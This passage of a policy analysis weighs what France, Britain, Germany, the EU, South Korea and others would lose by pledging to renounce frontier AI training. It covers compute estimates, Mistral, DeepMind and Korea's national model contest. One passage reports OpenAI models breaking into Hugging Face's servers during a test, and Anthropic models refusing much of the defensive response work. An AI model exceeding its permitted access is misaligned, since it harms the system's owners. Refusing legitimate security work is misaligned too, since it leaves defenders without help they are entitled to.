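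Whether the pool could compete at the frontier may depend on when its sites open. If all five sites used chips each equal to 2.3 H100s and could work on one run, they could supply about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The table compares that with the largest run in the year they open, starting from 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026.

| Year the sites open | Pool's share if the largest run grows fivefold a year | Pool's share if it grows threefold a year |
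|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 31% | 52% |
| 2028 | 6% | 17% |
| 2029 | 1% | 6% |

If the sites had opened in 2027, the pool would have been well within a factor of ten of the leaders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures for most countries suggest that a site takes two to three years to go from approval to operation, so one approved in early 2027 would open in 2029 or 2030. By then the pool would be far behind the leaders in either column, although newer, faster chips would narrow the gap somewhat.

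Abecassis and colleagues reply that the pool doesn't need to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less money, and suggest pursuing new methods that depend less on scale. This might work, but the American companies would be free to copy any method that succeeded.

The evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. The count of 87 leading researchers with ties to other countries includes people who were born in one of those countries but have since worked only for an American company. It ranks researchers by Google Scholar citations, which measure academic influence better than the ability to run a huge training project. Abecassis and colleagues think that good salaries and a public mission could bring many of them home. They also note that Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and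 data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A pool would have to attract a large group of them at about the same time, and American companies would presumably raise their pay to keep them.

The plan also assumes that the United States will keep selling chips to a project meant to reduce dependence on the United States, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that middle powers can do without American technology and capital. They expect that a bloc without the United States would either be too small to compete with China or need partners that democracies would find uncomfortable. They are not neutral, since they favour an American-led coalition, but their view fits the figures on compute.

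A middle-power pool could therefore reach the frontier, but this seems unlikely. A joint pledge by its likely members would remove that small chance and make frontier development smaller without slowing the leaders. The effect of a single member's pledge would depend on how much the others needed that member. The pool could continue without a country that contributed 2,000 chips, but it might collapse without France, which has Mistral and one of the largest planned supercomputers.

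### A coalition that would put pressure on the leaders

One proposal is for middle powers to form a binding agreement to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Without India or China, many large developing countries would have to join to meet the population condition.

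Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions and broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the agreement would recognise a right to use force in self-defence. Its designers hope that each new member would make it harder to stay outside, until one superpower joined and the others had to follow. They set the threshold at 20 per cent so that a group without either superpower could reach it, and members would not provoke the superpowers while the group was too weak to put pressure on them.

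Any slowdown under this plan would come mainly from the trade measures, since most members have no frontier development to stop. A state could renounce frontier AI without joining the embargo, but that pledge alone would do little to slow development.

One objection is that Washington would deal with the coalition's members separately. It could offer one a trade deal and threaten another with the loss of chips or military support, and the first few to leave would benefit. A government that believed superintelligence was two to five years away might also accept enormous economic losses to build it first.

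A defender of the plan conceded the point about American pressure and said the first version did not address it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. He also argued that a government that expects superintelligence to bring either extinction or permanent American domination would be hard to tempt with a trade deal, whereas one that joined for lesser reasons might give in. He thought economic measures could at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give members time to prepare military deterrence.

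The reply about motives is reasonable, but few governments seem to hold that belief. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, which any such coalition would want, had just signed an AI supply-chain declaration with Washington in November 2026. Heavy penalties for leaving would also make governments slower to join. A threat of force against two states with large nuclear arsenals is hard to take seriously. The coalition might still matter if it included the countries that supply essential chip-making equipment, but those countries would face the strongest American pressure.

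### How much a coalition can do without everyone

MIRI instead assumes that the United States and China join early. It argues that a coalition of these two, their close allies and the main chip suppliers could make frontier training impractical almost everywhere else. Outsiders could not buy advanced chips or rent them from members, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

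MIRI doesn't claim this would remove the danger, because outsiders could keep improving algorithms and hardware until a dangerous run needed fewer chips. But it thinks a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. In urgent cases, its draft lets a technical body tighten the limits immediately, for 30 days unless the members' council objects. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters. If outsiders continued development, the coalition could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable hardware.

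MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea is a discouraging one, since it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A frontier AI programme may be easier to hold back because its chips, unlike nuclear warheads, become uncompetitive after three years, and replacements come from very few factories.

This argument puts pledges in a rough order of importance, with the United States and China first. MIRI also considers it vital to include any other country that already has very large numbers of advanced chips. A state like Quillon, with 300 chips, could stay outside without much danger, but members would have to monitor it in case someone moved researchers or hardware there. If Quillon signed, members would save some of that expense, particularly in the early years, when few members would share the monitoring and many outsiders would need it. MIRI recommends that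 rich members pay most of these costs and give poorer ones access to supervised computing. This is probably a fair exchange for Quillon's pledge, even though Quillon would give up almost nothing by making it.

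## France, the United Kingdom and Germany

France, the United Kingdom and Germany each have a computer cluster that could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within 100 days. Only France has a domestic company that builds general-purpose models on about that scale. The table uses the same assumptions as before. The counts for Bruno, JUPITER and Munich come from Air Street Press (July 2026), and the count for Isambard-AI comes from its operator, the University of Bristol (2025).

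| Cluster | Chips | FLOP in 100 days | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno, France | 13,800 Grace-Blackwell | 1.1 × 10^26 | Mistral and its customers |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 GH200 | 8 × 10^25 | Scientists |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 10,000 Blackwell | 7.9 × 10^25 | Industrial companies |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 GH200 | 1.9 × 10^25 | Researchers and start-ups |

### How far Mistral is from the leaders

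A former Google DeepMind researcher and two former Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the parameters on 29 October. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Grace-Blackwell chips, a little over a quarter of the number in Bruno. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would take about 34 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 11 months to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Large 4's training compute is therefore almost certainly below California's threshold and may be above the EU's.

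Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best models whose parameters were already public, both Chinese, scored 32. Mistral says Large 4 roughly matches one of them, GLM-5.3, on a separate coding index. If Large 4 also matched GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index, it would be about 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

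Mistral's Large 4 preview could easily be further behind, because GLM-5.3 beat it by 45 to 38 on an older version of the index. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives those scores and reports that Artificial Analysis rated the preview the most capable model from outside the United States and China.

Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the full release. This raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 per cent (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. If Mistral used all 3,800 chips throughout those weeks, the extra training took at most about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A pledge set at the EU's threshold might have allowed this training if it counted as a separate run, but the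 MIRI draft's limit on further training would have stopped it after about eight hours.

Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index puts Large 4 at 51 per cent, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56 and 57, although the company's vice president of science told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Large 4 beats the leading American models on this index, but mainly because they refused to do some of the tasks. Both American models scored higher than Large 4 on the two component tests where they did not score near zero.

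Any estimate of the gap in months is partly guesswork. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments that the leading Chinese systems were three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026. Large 4 is level with good Chinese models at coding and probably behind them overall, so a gap of six months to a year between it and the best American models seems reasonable. The leading models have also improved since October. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a later Anthropic model, whose version it does not give, scored 65 on the index.

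### What France would lose

In February 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, put its annualised revenue above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* reported that by September the company expected annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion during the year. However, Mistral was unlikely to make a profit soon, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center*. A pledge might therefore cost France no profit for several years.

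Investors expect profits later. In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so investors in that round received about a seventh of the company. IT Pro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion, roughly forty times Mistral's.

Much of any future profit from Mistral would leave France. South Korea's Samsung led the funding round with the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund and the American firm PSG Equity. Dutch chip-machine maker ASML paid €1.3 billion for 11 per cent of the company in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists other investors, including Nvidia, funds managed by BlackRock, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the French state investment bank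 Bpifrance. If we assume that French investors hold half the shares and that a pledge would halve the company's value, France would lose about €5 billion, a quarter of the valuation.

Mistral has so many foreign shareholders that it might not count as domestically owned under a carelessly worded narrow pledge. France would give up almost nothing under a pledge that left Mistral out, and the pledge would achieve nothing. The verdicts below count Mistral as French because its headquarters and largest cluster are in France.

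After a pledge, Mistral could still rent out computing power and adapt existing models for customers such as Airbus and BMW. But it would lose one of its main selling points, which is that customers can get a European model and expect a better one next year. According to Mint, Mensch has said that Mistral can guarantee those improvements only by continuing to train its own models. If it stopped, it would have to build on Chinese or American open-weight models, which some of its customers chose Mistral to avoid.

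France would not immediately lose its fallback against a foreign cut-off either. Large 4's parameters are public and copies already downloaded could not be recalled, so French ministries and companies could keep running the model after a pledge. The loss would grow each year as foreign models improved while Large 4 stayed the same.

A domestic model can also help when foreign models are available but refuse the work. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face's security team first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to a Chinese open-weight model. In the same position, the French armed forces, which signed a three-year contract with Mistral, might strongly prefer not to rely on a Chinese model. But the Hugging Face case also shows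 that a foreign open-weight model can do the work.

With a line at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, a narrow pledge would probably make France give up real capacity, because Mistral would have to stop training models like its latest. At 10^26, Mistral could still train models of Large 4's size but could not use Bruno for a run much longer than three months. If the line is a tenth of the largest run, France has nothing to renounce for now, because Bruno cannot reach the extrapolated 2026 line of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

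The pledge would not slow the leading developers at any of these lines. It would remove Mistral, the strongest open-weight developer outside the United States and China, which would slightly reduce frontier development if Mistral counts as part of the frontier. France therefore passes the cost test at the lower lines but fails the effect test, or comes close to failing it, when it pledges alone. It still seems the clearest case outside the two leading countries of a state with a company to lose. No other state outside those two had a higher-rated model in October 2026, and Mistral owns the cluster it would use to train a larger one.

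### French gigawatts and foreign money

Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including Britain's HSBC and Japan's MUFG, to build the Bruno data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The site draws 44 megawatts, about 2 per cent of the 2 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for all European AI data centres by the end of 2026.

Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. At Bruno's ratio of chips to power, that would run about 63,000 chips, equivalent to 144,000 H100s. Mensch has said that the new funding will give Mistral roughly as much compute as the Chinese labs have. This is plausible if the plan goes ahead, because DeepSeek has ordered roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, fewer than Mistral's planned total. In 100 days, the full 200 megawatts could supply about 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be about 2 per cent of the largest training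 run of 2028, even if the largest run grows only threefold a year.

Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati investment fund MGX plan a much larger campus in France, with up to 1.4 gigawatts before 2030, according to French media reports relayed by Mreža's *Mistral prikuplja 750 mln eura za podatkovni centar kod Pariza*. With chips like Bruno's, the full campus would have about a million H100-equivalents and could supply about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than the extrapolated largest run of 2026. By 2029, that amount would be about 5 per cent of the largest run, again assuming threefold growth, though newer chips would do more with the same power.

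At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron highlighted a €10 billion commitment by the cloud company Fluidstack. In March 2026, FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL mobilise 705 millions d'euros pour son data center* reported that Fluidstack had apparently withdrawn from the Bruyères-le-Châtel project to focus on the American market. The partners had also apparently dropped a second project, in the commune of Bosquel.

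Demand for new French sites looks more solid than their construction schedule. In August 2026 ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts bought several years' worth of computing in advance from Mistral, which has not built it yet (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). The buyers will probably use most of it to run and adapt models, so a pledge would not necessarily cancel their orders.

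France would therefore give up only slightly more under a broad pledge than under a narrow one today, because Mistral is the main frontier developer training there. It would give up more if MGX or an American developer wanted to train at the gigawatt campus. The broad pledge might delay a foreign developer if France refused it such a site when the site was nearly finished and the developer had nowhere else large enough. On present plans, that cannot happen for several years.

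### Britain without DeepMind

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, would take about 54 days to reach 10^25 FLOP if one project had the whole machine, but many research groups share it. It belongs to the AI Research Resource, a set of public machines that the government plans to expand twentyfold by 2030 as part of more than £2 billion of spending on public computing. These figures come from *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an October 2026 opinion article in TechRadar by an employee of io.net, which sells access to chips.

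If the expansion produced computing equal to 20 Isambard-AIs, the UK would have the equivalent of about 109,000 GH200 chips. Linked together, they could supply about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That would exceed every fixed line considered so far, but it would be only about 0.2 per cent of the largest run of 2030 if the size of the largest run triples each year. The government would also have to take the chips away from all other users for those 100 days.

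Private plans are larger. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it and its partners would install up to 120,000 Blackwell chips in Britain, and Europe 2031 forecasts a British site of more than 500 megawatts by 2031. Many of these plans come from foreign companies, so a large share of the capacity would be British only by location.

In 2025 the government also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Fund to support British AI companies. That is less than the projected price of one leading training run in 2026. When the fund offered start-ups computing time, it received more than 200 applications in three months, requesting a total of more than 67 million hours on AI chips. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months at full capacity to supply that much. On H100-class chips, the requests total about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than one training run at California's threshold.

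An average application would be for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The TechRadar article gives the example of a young company that needs 500 chips for eight weeks. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would supply about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI line. A pledge at that line could therefore affect quite small British companies, while a pledge at the EU's line would affect few or none of them.

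Prabhakar and colleagues cite private AI investment of $4.5 billion in Britain in 2024, against $109.1 billion in the United States. Leaving DeepMind aside, no British-owned developer had a model rated above Large 4 in October 2026. Under a narrow pledge at 10^25 FLOP or above, Britain would therefore give up little more than the option to start a frontier programme later, and the pledge would not slow frontier development. Under a broad pledge, Britain would also lose foreign data-centre income that depended on frontier training.

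### Britain with DeepMind

The answer changes if Google DeepMind counts as British. The company started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It is still based there and leads development of Google's Gemini models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, eight points behind the leader. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, then apparently led the index until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it. Researchers in Britain therefore work at the frontier, but a US company owns their models and the chips that train them.

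The outcome depends on what the pledge covers.

| What the pledge covers | Effect on DeepMind | Cost to Britain | Effect on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| British-owned companies and state programmes | None | Small | None |
| Those, plus training on chips in Britain | Google moves any such training abroad | Small to moderate | Very little |
| Those, plus frontier research by anyone working in Britain | London staff stop, change field or leave | Large | A possible delay at Google |

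The first two rows correspond to the narrow and broad pledges. The third goes further by covering people who direct a training run in another country.

A rough calculation shows why the scenario in the third row would be so expensive. Suppose 2,000 DeepMind employees (an invented number) left Britain, and each would have been worth $400,000 a year to the rest of the economy, the figure used for Belvora. Britain would lose $4 billion over five years, not counting any companies those people might have started. The loss would be smaller if many stayed and worked on something else.

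Google already employs AI researchers in the United States and could offer its staff in Britain jobs there, but it would also lose time, mainly in replacing those who refused to move. The frontier as a whole would slow less, because Anthropic and OpenAI would carry on and might hire some of the staff. Britain would therefore give up a lot by making the pledge alone, but even with DeepMind included, it would delay the world's best models only slightly. The delay would be longer if Google had a clear lead at the time.

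DeepMind's presence also gives Britain less security than one might expect. The June 2026 directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar directive to Google would bar British staff in London from using a model they had helped to build. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at a British university, count only the United States and China as producer states and class Britain as dependent.

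Britain could ask for something in return for a pledge to renounce frontier AI because DeepMind matters to Google, but Britain can't offer to stop Gemini. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. Agreements like this suggest that the government expects to get its best models from American companies, wherever their researchers live.

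### Germany has the machines but no developer at the frontier

JUPITER's output is close enough to California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP that small changes in the assumptions would put Germany above or below it. The machine cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. The EU paid half, and the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. Deutsche Telekom, a German company, owns a cluster in Munich that could supply almost as much computing as JUPITER over 100 days. Europe 2031 also forecasts a German site of more than 500 megawatts by 2031, which could hold about 157,000 chips at Bruno's ratio of chips to power.

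Germany has no company that would use these chips for a frontier model. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once the main candidate, but in 2024 it shifted from competing to build the largest models to helping companies and governments use AI. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes well-regarded image generators, and DeepL, in Cologne, specialises in translation. Neither product is the kind of general-purpose model that a pledge covers.

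JUPITER's access rules matter as much as its speed. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that a high place in a supercomputer ranking does not mean a machine is suited to training models or open to outside users. JUPITER can clearly train models, but a government that wanted to train a national frontier model on it would have to displace the scientists who share it and find a team able to manage the training run.

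Under a narrow pledge at 10^25 FLOP or above, Germany would therefore mainly give up the option of building a model later. That option is more valuable to Germany than to most countries because it already has two suitable clusters and could start without waiting for chips. It would still need researchers and a company, and assembling those may take longer than the 34 days Large 4's cluster would need to reach the EU's threshold. A pledge at 10^24 FLOP would also stop some university research on JUPITER.

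At present, Germany would give up little more with a broad pledge than with a narrower one. A foreign developer in a hurry has little reason to train in Germany, where a new site takes much longer to build than in the United States. Neither version would slow frontier development. A pledge might matter for a joint European project, in which German chips and money could support a French developer.

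### The EU's shared machines

European governments already share some of their computing. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states, buys supercomputers and supports "AI factories" around them, where researchers and small companies can train and test models. The EU had selected 19 AI factories by October 2025. Some use existing machines, and others will get new ones.

LUMI-AI, in Finland, is one of the new machines. Kelly (2026) reported in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* on 1 September that EuroHPC had chosen the French computer maker Bull to lead the €387 million contract. This was Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised it. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 14,000 H100s and nothing else. Newer chips offer more computing for the money, but LUMI-AI will probably be closer in size to JUPITER than to an American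 frontier cluster.

AI gigafactories would each have about four times as many chips as the European Commission expected a typical AI factory to have. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. It had hoped to open the formal competition by the end of 2025 but had not done so by mid-2026.

| | AI factories | AI gigafactories |
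|---|---|---|
| Number | 19 selected by October 2025 | Up to five planned |
| Chips at each site | Often thousands, up to about 25,000 | About 100,000 |
| Status | Some running, others on order | No construction by mid-2026 |
| 100 days of computing at one site | Up to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP | About 8 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last row assumes Blackwell chips for both, which flatters the AI factories, since many of their machines use older ones.

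Shared machines such as LUMI-AI cannot be counted in full for every member, because two states cannot use the same chips at once. Crediting Finland with all of LUMI-AI and every other partner with its share would make the total for Europe too high. For a broad pledge, the machine belongs on the list of the state where it stands, but each state's share of machine time is a better guide to what its developers could use under a narrow pledge.

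The gigafactories should count only as a possible future loss. If the EU builds all five and lets one developer use them together, Europe might have the kind of joint contender that Abecassis and colleagues propose. If it divides them among dozens of companies, as it does with the AI factories, a pledge would prevent much less frontier development.

### What one member's pledge would leave open

If only France pledged, a narrow pledge would still bind Mistral at its planned data centre in Sweden, because it would cover French companies wherever they train. A pledge limited to French territory would let Mistral continue training in Sweden as soon as the site opened.

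Even the stricter promise would be hard to enforce inside the EU. Mistral's engineers could resign and join a new company in Munich without a visa, and many of Mistral's investors are already based outside France. The new company could download Large 4 and improve it, or rent Deutsche Telekom's cluster, which has more than twice as many chips as Mistral used to train the model. If Large 4 took 100 days to train, that cluster could repeat the run in about 38. The engineers would lose access to Mistral's private data and software, and the move would probably take months to organise. France would still have lost most of what it stood to lose from its pledge, while Europe would have a developer about as far from the frontier as Mistral is now.

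A pledge by Germany alone would not stop Mistral from training frontier models. A broad pledge would prevent it from training them on JUPITER or in Munich, but Bruno would remain available. The pledge would also have to specify whether Germany could help pay for a gigafactory in another state that trained frontier models. Without a rule on funding, Germany could keep its pledge while paying for frontier training abroad.

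An EU-wide pledge would close most of these routes, since engineers could no longer continue the work by moving to another member state. It would also end the prospect of a European frontier model trained in the gigafactories, so even members without a developer would give up a share of that project. The pledge would not cover Britain unless it joined separately, and DeepMind would be an obvious employer for anyone who left Mistral.

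## South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea, Japan and India have companies that train their own general-purpose models, but none of these companies is known to run a single cluster as large as Mistral's. The table uses the same assumptions as before and treats the chips in each row as if they could all work on one training run.

| Chips running in 2026 | Number | FLOP in 100 days | Main users |
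|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, government chips at cloud companies | 13,100 B200-class | up to 1.0 × 10^26 | Companies, universities and institutes |
| South Korea, sixth national supercomputer | 8,500 GH200 | 2.9 × 10^25 | Scientists |
| South Korea, Naver | 4,000 Blackwell | 3.1 × 10^25 | Naver and its customers |
| South Korea, SK Telecom | about 1,000 Blackwell | 8 × 10^24 | SK Telecom and its customers |
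| Japan, SoftBank | 4,000 Blackwell | 3.1 × 10^25 | SoftBank and its customers |
| Japan, ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 H200 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Researchers and companies |
| India, E2E Networks | 1,024 Blackwell | 8 × 10^24 | Cloud customers |

The figures for the company clusters come from Air Street Press, those for the public Japanese machine from Prabhakar and colleagues, and the two Korean government entries from HeadTopics' *엔비디아 최고경영자 사임, 한국 AI 기업 공급망 및 파트너십 영향은*. Only the first row reaches California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it is also the least realistic because several cloud companies host those chips at separate sites.

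### How many of South Korea's 260,000 chips have arrived

In 2025 Nvidia and South Korea announced that the country would get more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Naver's cloud business was to receive 60,000, Samsung and SK Group 50,000 each, the government at least 50,000, and Hyundai most of the rest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026. The next day, South Korea's science minister said Nvidia had reconfirmed the plan, according to 양 (2026), *정부 "젠슨 황 사임에도 엔비디아 GPU 26만장 공급 예정대로"*.

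The minister also said that the government had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 chips it is buying directly, and that the other 14,000 would arrive by early 2027. A planned National AI Computing Center is to supply 15,000 more. He gave these figures in B200 equivalents, but the 21,000 is close to the sum of the two government entries in the table. The official total therefore seems to count each GH200 in the supercomputer as one B200, although a GH200 is less than half as fast. The two batches are equivalent to about 39,000 H100s, while 21,600 actual B200s would be equivalent to about 50,000.

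About 8 per cent of the 260,000 chips had therefore reached the government by November. The Naver and SK Telecom clusters would raise the share delivered to about 10 per cent if they contain no government chips. There seems to be no public count of the chips that Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai have received, so the true share could be higher.

South Korea has more chips on the way. 최 (2026) reported in May, in *2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*, that the government had picked Samsung SDS, Naver Cloud and Elice to install chips under a 2 trillion won programme (about $1.5 billion). Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) reported that by late November the government had bought the equivalent of about 19,000 B200s during the year, and that the first systems with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips were in the country. Some of those purchases may not be running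 yet.

If all 260,000 chips arrived and each matched a B200, they would equal about 600,000 H100s. In 100 days they could supply 2 × 10^27 FLOP, about four-fifths of the compute extrapolated for the largest training run of 2026. But they would belong to at least five owners, and Samsung and Hyundai want theirs largely for factories, robots and cars. Naver's 60,000 chips, a better guide to what one developer might use, could supply about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

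Naver signed a deal worth up to $9 billion with the asset manager Brookfield for computing infrastructure, and in November Nvidia paid $1 billion for about 4 per cent of the company. HeadTopics reports that Naver plans to open a 55-megawatt AI site in Sejong in the first half of 2027 and expand it to 200 megawatts by 2028, which would match the capacity Mistral plans across Europe. Naver and Nvidia have also discussed gigawatt-scale data centres, partly to win customers in Europe and the Middle East (한 (2026), in *네이버-엔비디아, 초대형 AI 인프라 '동맹'…유럽·중동 소버린 공략한다*). A narrow pledge would stop Naver from training frontier models at any of these sites, wherever they were built.

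### The contest for a national model

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a contest to develop Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products build on. The goal was to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best systems. Five teams entered the first round. Judges remove the weakest teams in stages, and those that remain get government chips and data. In the first two rounds, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and users' opinions for 25.

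Entrants must train their models from scratch. Naver Cloud, once a favourite, was eliminated in January 2026 because it had fine-tuned existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. This rule makes the contest unusually sensitive to a pledge to renounce frontier AI. A pledge with a high enough threshold would still let Korean companies adapt foreign models, but the contest doesn't accept that as a substitute for training.

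NC AI, the games company NC's AI business, was eliminated in the same round. The government then offered a fourth place to eliminated teams and newcomers, but Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported. The start-up Motif Technologies took the place.

Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August, which put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The ministry still eliminated Motif from the contest because judges rated it lower on usability and practical application. Some people suspected that a team had tuned its model to the published tests, but Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to the ministry's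 answers in 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

Three teams remain, and the ministry will choose two of them in February 2027. LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion, up from 519 billion in its previous model (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). As of January, the third team, the start-up Upstage, planned to grow its models from about 100 billion parameters to 200 billion and later 300 billion.

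### How far Korean models are from the frontier

In October, Artificial Analysis called Mistral's Large 4 preview the most capable model from outside the United States and China, with a score of 38. That seems to conflict with Motif 3's score of 47, but Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index, so scores from different months may not be comparable. The best Korean and French models are probably close in capability, and it would be unwise to base a verdict on which is ahead.

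In November LG released its latest model, K-EXAONE 2.5, after eight more weeks of work on version 2.0. It beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three of four tests of AI agents, mostly by a point or two, and lost to GLM-5.3 on three of the four. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 59 to GLM-5.3's 64. 이 (2026) points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that LG ran these tests itself and chose DeepSeek's lightweight model for the comparison.

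The leading Korean models therefore seem to match some good Chinese open-weight models and trail others. That would put them, like Mistral's, about six months to a year behind the best American models, and possibly further.

In August Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the gap between Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the contest's first stage. In October he said it had widened since April, when Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion*. Both statements could be true if Korean models got closer to January's top models while the leaders moved ahead. By October, though, Ryu was also explaining why the country needed a larger programme.

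The chips supplied by the contest roughly limit how much training a team could have done with public support. The government planned to raise its allocation from about 768 B200s to about 1,000 in the second half of 2026. These figures appear to be per team. An official valued the allocation at about 40 billion won a team for six months. That is roughly $7 an hour for each chip if every team has 1,000, but about $20 if the three teams share 1,000, which is implausibly high.

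At 40 per cent utilisation, 768 B200s could supply about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, and 1,000 could supply 1.4 × 10^25. To cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with public chips alone, a team would have to use nearly all of them on one run for most of that time. Teams also need chips for experiments and can add their own, so the August models could be on either side of the threshold, though they seem more likely to be below it. All of them could easily have crossed the MIRI line of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 B200s would reach in about 13 days.

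### A frontier programme with ten thousand new chips

The larger programme is due to start in February or March 2027. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), possibly by buying shares in a new joint company, and participating companies must match its investment. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) gives the target as a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. President Lee Jae-myung set a higher target in his budget speech, saying the model should reach the highest performance in the world, according to Al Bayan's *كوريا الجنوبية تقر أكبر ميزانية في تاريخها بـ 610 مليارات دولار*.

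Most of the money, 3.85 trillion won, is for 10,000 Vera Rubin-class chips. Another 800 billion won is for about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The plan also sets aside 25 billion won to attract 20 leading researchers from abroad (조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*). The chip budget is about $285,000 a chip, roughly nine times the price of an H100 in 2025, so it presumably also pays for servers, networking and buildings.

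The National Assembly passed the science ministry's budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026), so the programme appears to have passed nearly unchanged.

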